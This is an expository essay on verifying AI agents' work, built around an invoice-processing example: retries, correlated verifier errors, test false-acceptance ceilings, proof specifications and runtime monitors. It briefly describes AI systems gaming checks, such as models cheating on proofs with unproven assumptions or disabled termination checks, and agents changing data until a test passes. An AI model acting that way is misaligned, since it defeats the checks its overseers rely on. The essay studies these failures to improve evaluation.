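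Suppose the agent posts the invoice for €1,224. The accounting system saves the entry, but the reply gets lost and the agent receives a timeout. It would see the same timeout if the request had never arrived or was still waiting in a queue. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, score an agent's choice against all three possibilities, because a retry that happens to turn out well may still have been a gamble. For the invoice, the number of entries at the end would be:

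| Agent's next step | Request never ran | Entry saved, reply lost | Request still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry without a key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Look for the entry, retry without a key if it is missing | 1 | 1, or 2 if the lookup is out of date | 2 |
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Assume success | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An AI system that checks whether an action went through before retrying it can still duplicate the action if the original request is in progress. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated actions in simulated business services. The six strongest models did so in 0.5% of trials when the action had gone through and only the reply was lost, but in 56% when the request was still in progress.

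If, in one month, 20 of the company's postings were still in progress after a timeout (an invented figure), that rate would produce about 11 duplicates. The company tolerates only five double payments, so it would have to find most of the duplicates before the payment run.

Li proves that an agent cannot solve this problem by checking, however long it checks, if requests can be delayed indefinitely. If a request really failed, the agent must retry at some point. Suppose it does so after ten minutes of finding nothing. A request that takes 11 minutes looks exactly the same for those ten minutes, so the agent also retries that one and creates a duplicate.

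Waiting works if the maximum delay is known. When the delay was always 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds and then checking resulted in exactly one action in 99% of trials. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour achieved this in only 84% of trials. If every service accepted keys and software attached them automatically, the figure was 94% without the long wait.

Before the agent retries the posting, a safe recovery procedure therefore has to check the following:

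1. Did the first request carry a key that the accounting system honours? If so, the agent can retry with the same key and the same data, as long as the system still remembers the key.
2. If there was no key, does the main ledger already contain an entry for this supplier and invoice number? If so, the agent compares its details with the invoice and doesn't post again. A search index is not good enough, because it may be out of date.
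3. If there is no entry, has the first request definitely ended? The agent needs either a status report that says so or a guaranteed time limit that has passed.
4. If the agent can't establish this, it must send the case to a clerk.

The accounting system can also reject a second entry with the same supplier and invoice number. This makes it harmless to retry without checking for the first entry, but the agent must then understand that the rejection means the entry already exists, and not change the invoice number and try again.

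Keys help only if the agent uses them correctly. In RetryBench, the model GPT-5.6 Luna had a valid key and also saw an invalid one. It retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 trials when the prompt called the invalid key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two related models, Sol and Terra, chose the valid key every time. Having ordinary software store and attach the key is safer than letting the model choose.

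### Undoing a mistaken action

Sometimes every tool works but the agent takes the wrong action, such as posting 21 cartons instead of 12. To test recovery, the company can start a run with the wrong entry already posted and let the agent find the purchase order. The final accounts should contain a reversal of the wrong entry and one correct entry. If the agent only posts the correct entry, the company will owe the supplier for both.

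The test should include cases in which the payment run has already taken place and the right response is to alert a clerk. It should also make some reversals time out, since an agent that retries may reverse the entry twice and create a new error. The original failure still counts even if the reversal succeeds. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, which is sensible because the customer was still charged twice.

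### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

The main objection to these tests is that a system may handle the faults its testers thought of but fail on others. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a detector that caught all 32 silent failures planted in one model's runs and all 21 in another's. The paper explains that this happened "by construction", because the detector's rules checked for certain missing tools and the planted faults removed exactly those tools.

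A set of simulated faults can also omit entire types of failure. *SilentProbe* (2026) points out that an existing set of simulated tool errors doesn't include cases where a service ignores part of a request. If the invoice agent asks for unpaid invoices and receives paid ones as well, the result looks complete and its figures are correct, but the agent may pay some invoices twice.

One reply is to draw faults from incidents, as Iannillo and colleagues did. They classified 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public software projects, and about 71% of the faults in the resulting mix were explicit error messages. But people often miss silent failures and so don't report them. The mix also leaves out truncated data, which led to more fabrication than any other fault in the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues. The company should start with incident records, then compare a random sample of tool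 results with the original records to look for failures that nobody reported.

Evaluators can also compare how the system handles planted and natural errors to check whether the planted ones are realistic. Kraishan's runs without planted faults happened to contain some genuine error messages, and the agents acknowledged 90% of them, close to the 91.3% for planted ones. This is good evidence that the planted loud faults were realistic. The experiment did not include this comparison for silent failures.

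The same question decides whether error seeding works. This technique, which Harlan Mills developed in 1972 for computer programs, uses planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain undetected. If a tester plants S errors, and a check finds v of these and n real errors, the estimated total number of real errors is

N = S × n / v

Error seeding assumes that a check is equally likely to find planted and real errors, according to *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013). *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) cites evidence that people tend to plant simpler errors, and that seeding has estimated the number of easy errors well but not the number of hard ones. For neural networks, *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) expresses doubt that anyone can ensure that planted faults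 are as hard to find as real ones.

The invoice audit shows how wrong the estimate can be. The checker found 11 of the agent's 16 omissions. If a tester also planted 50 omissions and the checker found 48 of them, the formula would give 50 × 11 / 48, or about 11.5 real omissions. That would suggest the checker missed at most one real omission, when it actually missed five.

The company can discover this only because clerks worked out the right entries independently. Where it can check the system's work against theirs, it should use the detection rate for real errors. Some faults are too rare to measure this way and have to be planted. A poor result on planted faults is a clear warning, since real ones are probably no easier to handle, but a good result is much weaker evidence that the system can handle real faults.

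## How much repeated checking adds when checks share errors

Running the same check twice may catch more errors than running it once. In the invented test, the agent's own model accepted 30% of the agent's wrong entries when it checked them in a fresh context. Suppose the company sends every rejected entry to a clerk instead of letting the agent revise it, so checking can't turn a correct entry into a wrong one. One check lets through 120 of the 400 wrong entries a month, or 1.2% of all invoices. If a second check also misses 30% of the errors that reach it, 36 remain, or 0.36% of all invoices, which is within the limit of 0.5%.

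This calculation is valid only if the checks are independent, meaning that an error that gets past the first check is no more likely than any other to get past the second. Independence is unlikely when the same model reads the same scan twice.

### Programs written separately that fail together

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) traces the idea of getting reliability from repetition to the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1956, he analysed how to build a reliable system from unreliable components, assuming each component had the same constant chance of failing.

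Software engineers later applied similar reasoning to programs. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely be wrong at once.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The programs ran on a million random inputs. Each was right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

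About half the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or that testing removes the unusual faults and leaves the common ones.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they tested. Some supporters of N-version programming still disputed it, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the programmers' working environment would do little to prevent faults that cause versions to fail together. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*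 that no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently at the very low failure rates life-critical systems need.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Using three programming languages, 23 models produced 48 programs that passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Changing the language often made no difference. Among the 146 pairs of programs in different languages that both had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

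Ron and colleagues also calculated that having the programs vote in threes would cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. They present this as strong evidence that the method is useful. However, one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Without it, that average would be about 173. Much of the gain therefore comes from outvoting one program, which the developers could have replaced.

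The average trio failed on 131 inputs, and the worst trios failed on 419. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been about 0.3. Voting helped much less than that because two programs with the same fault outvote the third.

### Why later checks catch less

In the invoice company's arrangement, an error gets through only if every check accepts it. Han's model describes this case by giving each error its own probability, α, of getting past a single check. This probability is low for errors that are easy to notice and high for errors the checker usually misses.

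Suppose the agent makes 200 easy errors, which the checker accepts 5% of the time, and 200 hard ones, which it accepts 55% of the time. The first check accepts 10 of the easy errors and 110 of the hard ones, or 30% of the total. Almost all the errors left for the second check are therefore hard, and it accepts 61 of the 120, or 51%, even though the checker is no worse than before.

More generally, an error with probability α of fooling one check has probability α^k of fooling k checks. The share of all errors that survive k checks is the average of this:

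m_k = E[α^k]

Statisticians call this the k-th moment of the distribution of α. The first moment, m₁, is the ordinary false acceptance rate.

The correlation between two verdicts on the same error measures how much errors differ in this respect:

ρ = (m₂ − m₁²) / (m₁(1 − m₁))

The correlation between repeated checks is 0 if every error has the same chance of getting through, and 1 if the checker always accepts some errors and always rejects the rest. A checker that gives the same verdict every time it sees the same input therefore has a correlation of 1, and running it a second time adds nothing.

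Rearranging the formula gives the share of errors that survive two checks:

m₂ = m₁² + ρm₁(1 − m₁)

If each check accepts 30% of wrong entries and the checks' errors have a correlation of 0.3, both checks accept 9% plus 6.3%, or 15.3%, of wrong entries. Two checks therefore leave 61 wrong entries instead of the 36 they would leave if their errors were independent. That is 0.61% of all invoices, which is over the limit.

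For three or more checks, the result also depends on how α varies between errors. Han mostly uses a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves with two parameters, a and b. The false acceptance rate is a / (a + b) and the correlation is 1 / (a + b + 1), so the invoice example has a = 0.7 and b = 1.63. After an error has passed j checks, the chance that it passes the next one is

(a + j) / (a + b + j)

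This gives 30% for the first check, 51% for the second, 62% for the third and 86% for the tenth. Three checks leave 38 wrong entries, or 0.38%, which meets the limit. The table compares this with independent checks and with a checker that has a blind spot:

| Number of checks | Wrong entries left if checks are independent | With correlation 0.3 | With 15% of errors in a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
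| 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 36 | 61 | 71 |
| 3 | 11 | 38 | 62 |
| 5 | 1 | 20 | 60 |
| 10 | 0 | 7 | 60 |

If the company assumes its checks are independent, it will underestimate how many errors get through. The underestimate is small at first but grows quickly as checks are added. With two checks, the company would expect a little over half of the errors that actually get through. With five, it would expect one error to get through when 20 actually do.

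Han is an independent researcher, and the paper is a theoretical note. Its experiments use only simulated data from the kind of model it assumes, so they confirm the algebra and the estimation methods but not that real checkers behave this way. The model assumes that verdicts on a given error are independent once α is known, and that one number is enough to describe each error. Han acknowledges that this suits repeated runs of one checker better than a mixture of different models. The central result should still hold, because whenever some errors are harder to notice than others, the errors left for later checks are harder to catch.

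### The limit set by a blind spot

In the last column of the table, the checker accepts 15% of the agent's errors however many times it checks them. It also accepts about 18% of the other errors on each check, so it still accepts 30% on average. Extra checks soon remove nearly all of the other errors, but the 60 in the blind spot remain. They are 0.6% of all invoices, so no number of checks brings the agent within its limit.

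Blind spots of different sizes can produce the same measured correlation. With a false acceptance rate of 30% and a correlation of 0.3, the blind spot could contain between 0% and about 11% of the errors. A blind spot of 15% would imply a correlation of at least 0.41. At 11%, three checks would leave 49 wrong entries instead of the 38 that the beta distribution predicts, and ten checks would leave 46 instead of 7. The false acceptance rate and the correlation are therefore a reasonable guide to the results of two or three checks, but not of ten.

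Han used a simulation to see how many verdicts it takes to recognise a blind spot. One simulated checker always accepted 10% of errors, while another accepted those same errors 97% of the time. After five verdicts per error, the results looked nearly the same, and it took about 50 to separate them clearly. The company rarely needs to make this distinction, because an error that gets through 97% of the time still has a 74% chance of surviving ten checks, and the company can't afford enough checks to remove it.

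### Estimating the correlation from two verdicts

The company can estimate the correlation from the agent's own errors, the 80 wrong entries that its audit found. It runs the check twice on each one in separate fresh contexts, with the same settings as in use, and counts how often both runs accept the entry. Invented results might look like this:

| Verdicts on a wrong entry | Number of entries |
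|---|---|
| Both runs accept it | 12 |
| One run accepts it and the other rejects it | 24 |
| Both runs reject it | 44 |
| Total | 80 |

The checker accepted in 48 of its 160 verdicts, so m₁ is 30%. Both runs accepted 12 of the 80 entries, so m₂ is 15%, compared with the 9% expected if the runs were independent. The correlation is (0.15 − 0.09) / 0.21, or about 0.29.

The company can predict the effect of two checks directly from the 15%, and expect 60 wrong entries to get through each month. It needs the correlation only to predict the effect of more checks than it has run, and it can test that prediction with a third run. If the beta curve holds, about 7 or 8 of the 80 entries should get past all three checks.

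Two verdicts per error are enough in principle to estimate the correlation between checks, but the estimate also needs many errors. In Han's simulation, two verdicts on each of 4,000 cases gave an estimate of 0.274 when the true correlation was 0.30. With only 80 errors, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5.

### False alarms add up as well

Each extra check can also reject more correct entries. Three checks with a correlation of 0.3 send the clerk 362 of the 400 wrong entries. The clerk can take 500 invoices, which leaves room for 138 of the 9,600 correct ones. If false alarms are independent, each check can reject at most about 0.48% of correct entries to stay within that limit. The checker from the invented month rejects 1% of them, so three checks at that rate would send the clerk 647 invoices.

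False alarms may also be correlated, which would leave the clerk fewer invoices to review. If the same unusual but correct invoices trigger every check, the clerk sees each of them only once.

At full load, the clerk makes ten mistakes a month. Added to the 38 wrong entries that the checks missed, they bring the total to 48, just within the limit. If the checker's blind spot is as large as the measurements allow, the total is 59 and the company misses its target.

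The effect is worse if the system discards rejected answers. In another of Han's examples, half of a model's answers are right, and each check accepts on average 67% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Among the answers that pass every check, the share that is right rises to 78.7% after five checks but falls to 62.3% after 20. It falls because fewer right answers than wrong ones nearly always pass here, so a long series of checks removes right answers faster than wrong ones.

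For the invoice company, more checks can't increase the number of wrong entries that the agent posts. They can only overload the clerk.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

A check by a different model should share fewer errors with the first check than another run of the same model would. The available measurements seem to disagree about how many errors different models share.

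Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, the study compared pairs of models from a group of 349. When both models were wrong, they chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% at random.

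Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from a company called Writer, chose the same answer on over 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. This overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever it matched the grading model's own answer.

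In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied a task much closer to checking, in which models read long research reports or records of coding agents' work and decided whether each met a written requirement. Among three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7), errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding. Peng and colleagues conclude that strong judges are not interchangeable, and that their errors depend more on the model than on how hard the requirement is.

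The figures differ mainly because they measure different things. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Peng and colleagues measured how often models were wrong on the same items. Their judges could answer only yes or no, so two judges who were both wrong always gave the same answer, and the measure used by Kim and colleagues would be 100% on that task.

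An overlap of 16% is also well above chance, if overlap means the errors two judges share divided by all the errors either makes. These judges were wrong on roughly 7% of research items and 13% of coding items, taking the average of their error rates on positive and negative cases. Independent judges with those error rates would overlap by only about 4% on research and 7% on coding. The measured figures are three to four times as high, which corresponds to a correlation of a little over 0.2.

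A higher estimate comes from Kohli (2026), which Han cites. In that study, nine frontier judges from seven model families together provided only about as much information as two independent votes. If every pair of judges is equally correlated, this implies a correlation of about 0.44.

Multiple-choice questions may also exaggerate agreement, because question writers often include a tempting wrong option. A mistake in the answer key would have a similar effect, since two accurate models would both choose the right option and both be marked wrong. This might partly explain why agreement rises with accuracy. Most of the models Kim and colleagues tested are now old, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Peng and colleagues' study is better evidence about recent checkers, although it combines false acceptances with false rejections and its judges mostly assessed other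 models' work.

These results don't support treating different models as independent, but combining them can still help. In the invented test of two checkers, the agent's own model accepted 24 of the 80 wrong entries and the second model accepted 12. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same 3 or 4 entries. At worst, both would accept all 12, and the agent's own model would catch nothing the second had missed. If the company found that both accepted 7, or 8.75% of the errors, 35 wrong entries a month would get past both. Two different models would then miss slightly fewer errors than three runs of the agent's own model, and would probably raise fewer false alarms.

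Running the same judge repeatedly has a more limited use. Peng and colleagues also had models judge the same item several times and took the majority verdict. Accuracy improved for the first three to five votes and then hardly changed. Voting averages out random variation between runs, but it can't correct a mistake that the judge makes consistently.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes the strongest success for repeated sampling. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made all of them correctly with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before it answers.

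MAKER makes a separate call to the model for each move. The prompt contains the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats the call until one answer has k more votes than any other. If the model is right with probability p and all its errors are the same wrong answer, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

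1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

Suppose the model is right 99% of the time on single moves. With a margin of three votes, about one step in a million goes wrong, so the chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error is 34%. A margin of four raises that chance to 99%. Each extra vote in the margin cuts the error rate per step by a factor of about 99, so the system can handle a task 99 times as long with the same chance of success. The required margin therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. GPT-4.1 mini was more accurate than this, and Meyerson and colleagues used a margin of three.

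The formula assumes independent votes, and Meyerson and colleagues took steps to make that assumption more realistic. MAKER discards any answer that is very long or in the wrong format and asks the model again, even if a program could repair the format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Meyerson and colleagues suspected that long or misformatted answers come from a confused state that leads to the same error repeatedly.

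To test whether errors were independent, the researchers counted the steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Independent errors would produce one or two such steps at most. The researchers found many more when they accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers instead reduced the number, but some correlation was still visible. One step took 18 rounds to decide, although most needed only three.

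An earlier test had not revealed this. In two separate runs over a sample of 10,000 steps, no step was wrong both times. At around one error per 1,000 answers, each run would contain only about ten errors, too few to reveal a small group of unusually hard steps. An invoice company that tests its checker on a small sample could miss a rare shared error in the same way.

The result shows that voting can make an unreliable model extremely reliable when its errors are mostly random slips. The puzzle suits voting unusually well because each step has one correct answer, and the prompt contains a procedure that works throughout and all the information needed to find that answer. The model was therefore much more likely to be right than wrong on a typical step. Meyerson and colleagues say that they tested whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can devise one, and that some tasks may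 not divide into steps this small.

Voting makes errors more likely when a model is wrong more often than right. If a smudge leads the invoice agent to read 12 as 21 in 60% of attempts, a vote with a margin of three will choose 21 about 77% of the time. The votes would also look like strong agreement, giving the company less reason to send the invoice to a clerk.

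## What tests, proofs and run-time checks can establish

If a smudge makes most models read 12 as 21, more votes won't help, but checking the reading against the purchase order will expose the error. Passing that check shows only that the values it compares match.

For example, suppose the invoice agent compares the total of each entry with the total printed on the invoice. This check can't detect a wrong cost centre, because the cost centre doesn't affect the total. In the invented breakdown of the agent's errors, 24 of 80 were wrong cost centres. At that rate, the check would miss 120 of the 400 errors a month, more than twice the company's limit, even if the comparison itself never went wrong.

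### Tests and the resampling ceiling

A software test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones. A pass proves that the program gave the expected results on those inputs in that environment. It does not prove that the expected results are right, or that the program works correctly on any other input.

Coding agents often generate programs in a loop until one passes the tests. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), giving a model 250 attempts at each of a set of real software problems raised the share it solved from 15.9% to 56%, if every program that passes the tests is counted as correct.

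Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show why such gains have a ceiling. Suppose a share p of a model's attempts are right, and the tests accept all of these and a share f of the wrong ones. Then p of all attempts are right and accepted, and (1 − p)f are wrong and accepted. The loop discards the rest, so the chance that the program it finally accepts is right is

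p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If 30% of attempts are right, and the tests accept all of those and 10% of the wrong ones, then 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.07), or 81%, of accepted programs are right. Using more computation to generate more attempts can't raise this share, because each new attempt has the same chance of being wrong and passing.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a limited number of attempts, N. If a is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all, the chance of ending with a right program is

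(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

In the example, a is 30% and s is 37%:

| Attempts allowed | Ends with a right program | Ends with a wrong program | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 7% | 63% |
| 2 | 49% | 11% | 40% |
| 5 | 73% | 17% | 10% |
| 10 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| No limit | 81% | 19% | 0% |

The success rate rises from 30% to 80% over ten attempts, but the share of tasks that end with a wrong program also rises, from 7% to 19%. The second figure matters more for assessing adequacy, because the system can escalate a task when no program passes, but a wrong program that passes goes into use.

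Iyengar's formula also covers tests that reject correct programs. If the tests in the example rejected 20% of them, the ceiling would fall to 77%. If the tests accepted no incorrect programs, the ceiling would be 100% as long as they accepted some correct ones, and rejecting the others would only increase the number of attempts needed.

The ceiling is lower when some tasks are harder than others. Suppose the model is right in 55% of attempts on half the tasks and 5% on the other half, which still averages 30%. The ceiling is then 92% for the easier half and 34% for the harder half, or 63% on average. Most of the easier tasks produce a passing program within a few attempts, so later attempts are mostly on the harder ones. As a result, 56% of programs that first pass on the fifth attempt are wrong, compared with 19% of those that pass on the first.

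Stopping early is therefore worthwhile. If releasing a wrong program does as much harm as releasing a right one does good, the best limit in this example is four attempts, even if computation costs nothing. Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real programs from several models. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit for the four models they compared was five attempts or fewer. When the harm was great enough, the best choice was not to use the model at all.

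Their experiments used HumanEval and MBPP. The original tests served as the checker, and a much larger set of hidden tests determined which programs were correct. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. The checker accepted a program that also turned decimals into whole numbers, because the original tests contained only whole numbers. If those tests had also been the measure of success, the program would have counted as correct.

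Stroebl and colleagues also found that programs that pass the tests are more often wrong when they come from weaker models. In Iyengar's study of 17 models, however, the tests accepted only 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weak Vicuna-7B but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Both results can be true because the stronger model writes far fewer wrong programs. At these acceptance rates, if the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The models are old, but the same calculation applies to any model.

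### When the tests are wrong

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. An agent has to fix each one without seeing the tests used to grade its fix. Developers wrote many of these tests to check one particular fix, and studies have since found that the tests pass some incorrect fixes and fail some correct ones.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for false acceptances by adding tests for code that the original tests didn't reach. They also had language models write plausible but wrong fixes, then added tests to reject those. Thirty leading agents had produced 11,041 fixes that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of them. In one task, the program had to convert a database password to text before using it. The original tests tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 fixes without the conversion passed.

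Two earlier studies cited in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) found fewer false acceptances. One found that 7.8% of passing fixes from three systems were wrong, and the other found that 12.75% of the 251 fixes it examined were wrong but passed. The newer figure may be somewhat too high, because stronger tests can also reject correct fixes. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the reference fix. They revised or removed those tests before the main comparison but may have missed others.

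OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that looked for false rejections. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. In 59.4% of the problems, they found serious faults in the tests or the description. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description didn't. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct fix that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out.

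The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests are likely to be common. Even if the other 362 problems had no faults, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16% of the full set. The two results are compatible because Yu and colleagues examined fixes that had passed the tests, while OpenAI examined problems that models had failed.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracts that advice and estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. OpenAI's audit again found both overly strict tests and tests that accept incomplete fixes. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which describes an independent audit of the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. Models now pass up to 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, the best model must be passing at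 least a third of the broken ones, through weak tests, lucky guesses or knowledge of the original fix.

A false rejection only lowers the score in a benchmark, but in a self-correction loop it makes the agent revise a correct program, which may introduce an error. For example, if a test requires the supplier's name to match the database character for character, "Mueller GmbH" fails when the database has "Müller GmbH". An agent that keeps changing the supplier until the test passes could end up paying another company.

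Some tests also give different results for the same program. Brown and colleagues found such tests in 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. If a wrong program passes a test 20% of the time and the agent reruns the test until it passes, the program has an 89% chance of passing within ten runs. The company should set the number of runs in advance and require the program to pass all of them.

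To measure both kinds of test error on its own work, a company needs a reviewer or a separate set of tests to check random samples of the programs that passed and of those that failed.

### Proofs and what they are about

A proof checker is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. To prove something about a program, someone first writes a specification in a formal language. Its preconditions define which inputs it covers, and its postconditions define what must be true of the program's results. If the checker accepts the proof, the program meets the postconditions for every input that satisfies the preconditions, including inputs nobody thought to test.

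This guarantee assumes that the checker is sound, and that the compiler and computer carry out the program as written. It also covers only what the specification requires, so a program can satisfy a weak specification and still be wrong.

Suppose a program selects invoices for the payment run, and its postcondition is that every invoice on its list is approved and due. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, but no invoices would be paid. The company could add that every approved and due invoice must be on the list. A program that lists each invoice twice would satisfy both conditions and cause duplicate payments, so the specification also has to rule out repeated invoices.

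A proof's guarantee also applies only when its preconditions hold. The proof might assume that each invoice appears under only one number. If a clerk scans the same invoice twice and the system gives the copies different numbers, the program may pay both, even though the proof is valid.

If the checker is sound and the specification is complete, no wrong program can pass, so the false acceptance rate f is zero and the resampling ceiling is 100%. If the specification is weak, f is the share of wrong programs that satisfy it, and the ceiling falls below 100%.

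Language models can now write many specifications themselves. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) removed everything except the code, comments and tests from 110 existing programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 then wrote the specifications and the additional statements needed for the proofs. The checker accepted a result for 47.3% of the programs on the first attempt. When the models could use its error messages to try again, it accepted a result for 98.2% within eight attempts.

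This is a strong result for external feedback, but it shows only that the models could complete the proofs, not that the specifications were right. Faria and colleagues compared the specifications with ones written by experts and found them logically equivalent for 106 of the 110 programs. Of the other four, three omitted a precondition and one had a postcondition that demanded more than the task required.

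In Dafny, the checker can try to prove a test's expected result from the specification alone, without looking at the program. If it can't, the specification may be too weak. Faria and colleagues examined 165 failed attempts and found 7 in which the checker had accepted the program's own proof and only the tests revealed a weak or missing postcondition. The tests probably prevented more errors of this kind.

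One of these specifications was for a program that searches a list and returns the position of a value, or −1 if the value isn't there. The specification set conditions for results of −1 and for results of zero or more, but it didn't rule out other negative numbers, so a program that returned −7 for every search would have satisfied it.

A model can cheat on a proof by adding a statement that tells the checker to assume something without proof, or by switching off the check that the program eventually finishes. Faria and colleagues prohibited both in their instructions, and they still recommend that a person inspect the results. An ordinary program could also search for such statements and reject any proof that contains them.

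The programs averaged 23 lines, and each came with good tests, so the success rate may be much lower for large systems. At the invoice company, proofs are most useful for the ordinary programs around the agent, such as the one that selects payments. A proof can't establish that the scan shows 12 cartons, because that depends on what is written on the paper.

### Checking intermediate steps as the model writes them

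Tests and proofs usually examine finished work. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, check equations while a model is still working on a mathematics problem:

1. A program looks for completed equations in the model's text as it appears.
2. A computer algebra system calculates both sides. If the equation contains variables, it substitutes sample values for them.
3. If the sides disagree, the program stops the model and deletes anything written after the faulty step.
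4. It adds a note that the step is wrong, with the two values, and the model continues from there.

Each check takes about 22 to 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor and needs no extra call to a model. In tests on 2,700 problems with three open-weight models, answers became 6% to 7% longer. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for the strongest model, and by 3.0 and 1.4 percentage points for the other two.

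The checker found a violation in 22% to 72% of the answers that were wrong without it, depending on the model. With corrections, 21% to 51% of these wrong answers became right. That range probably overstates the effect of the corrections, because the models solved many problems only some of the time and would have got some right on a second attempt anyway. The net reduction in wrong answers, 1.8% to 14.9%, is a better measure.

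The final answer can also be right when the checker finds a violation. The checker flagged at least 53% of the strongest model's answers, although only 37.6% of its unaided answers were wrong. Since the checker found violations in at most 72% of the wrong answers, it must have flagged about 40% or more of the right ones. The model may have recovered from some of these errors on its own. In other cases the checker may have been wrong, because it tests each equation without the problem's assumptions. A system that withheld every flagged answer would therefore withhold many correct ones.

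A pass, too, shows only that the two sides agreed for the values tried. It doesn't show that the equation was relevant, that the model understood the problem, or that the errors it made in words were harmless. The invoice entry with 21 cartons instead of 12 would pass, because its arithmetic is consistent.

These checks are still worth adding where they take this little effort, because they remove some errors before later work builds on them. The company should treat them as a way to lower the agent's initial error rate, and then measure how many errors remain.

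### A simple controller that takes over

A system that controls a moving machine needs a way to keep it safe after detecting an error. In the Simplex arrangement, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the machine. A monitor tracks the machine's state and switches control to a much simpler, trusted controller while that controller can still keep the machine safe.

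A hypothetical drone flies towards a wall at 10 metres per second under the control of a neural network. Its simple backup controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared, so the drone needs 10 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every 0.2 seconds, the drone can travel another 2 metres before the monitor switches to the backup. If the distance measurement can also be wrong by 1 metre, the monitor has to switch when the measured distance is still at least 13 metres.

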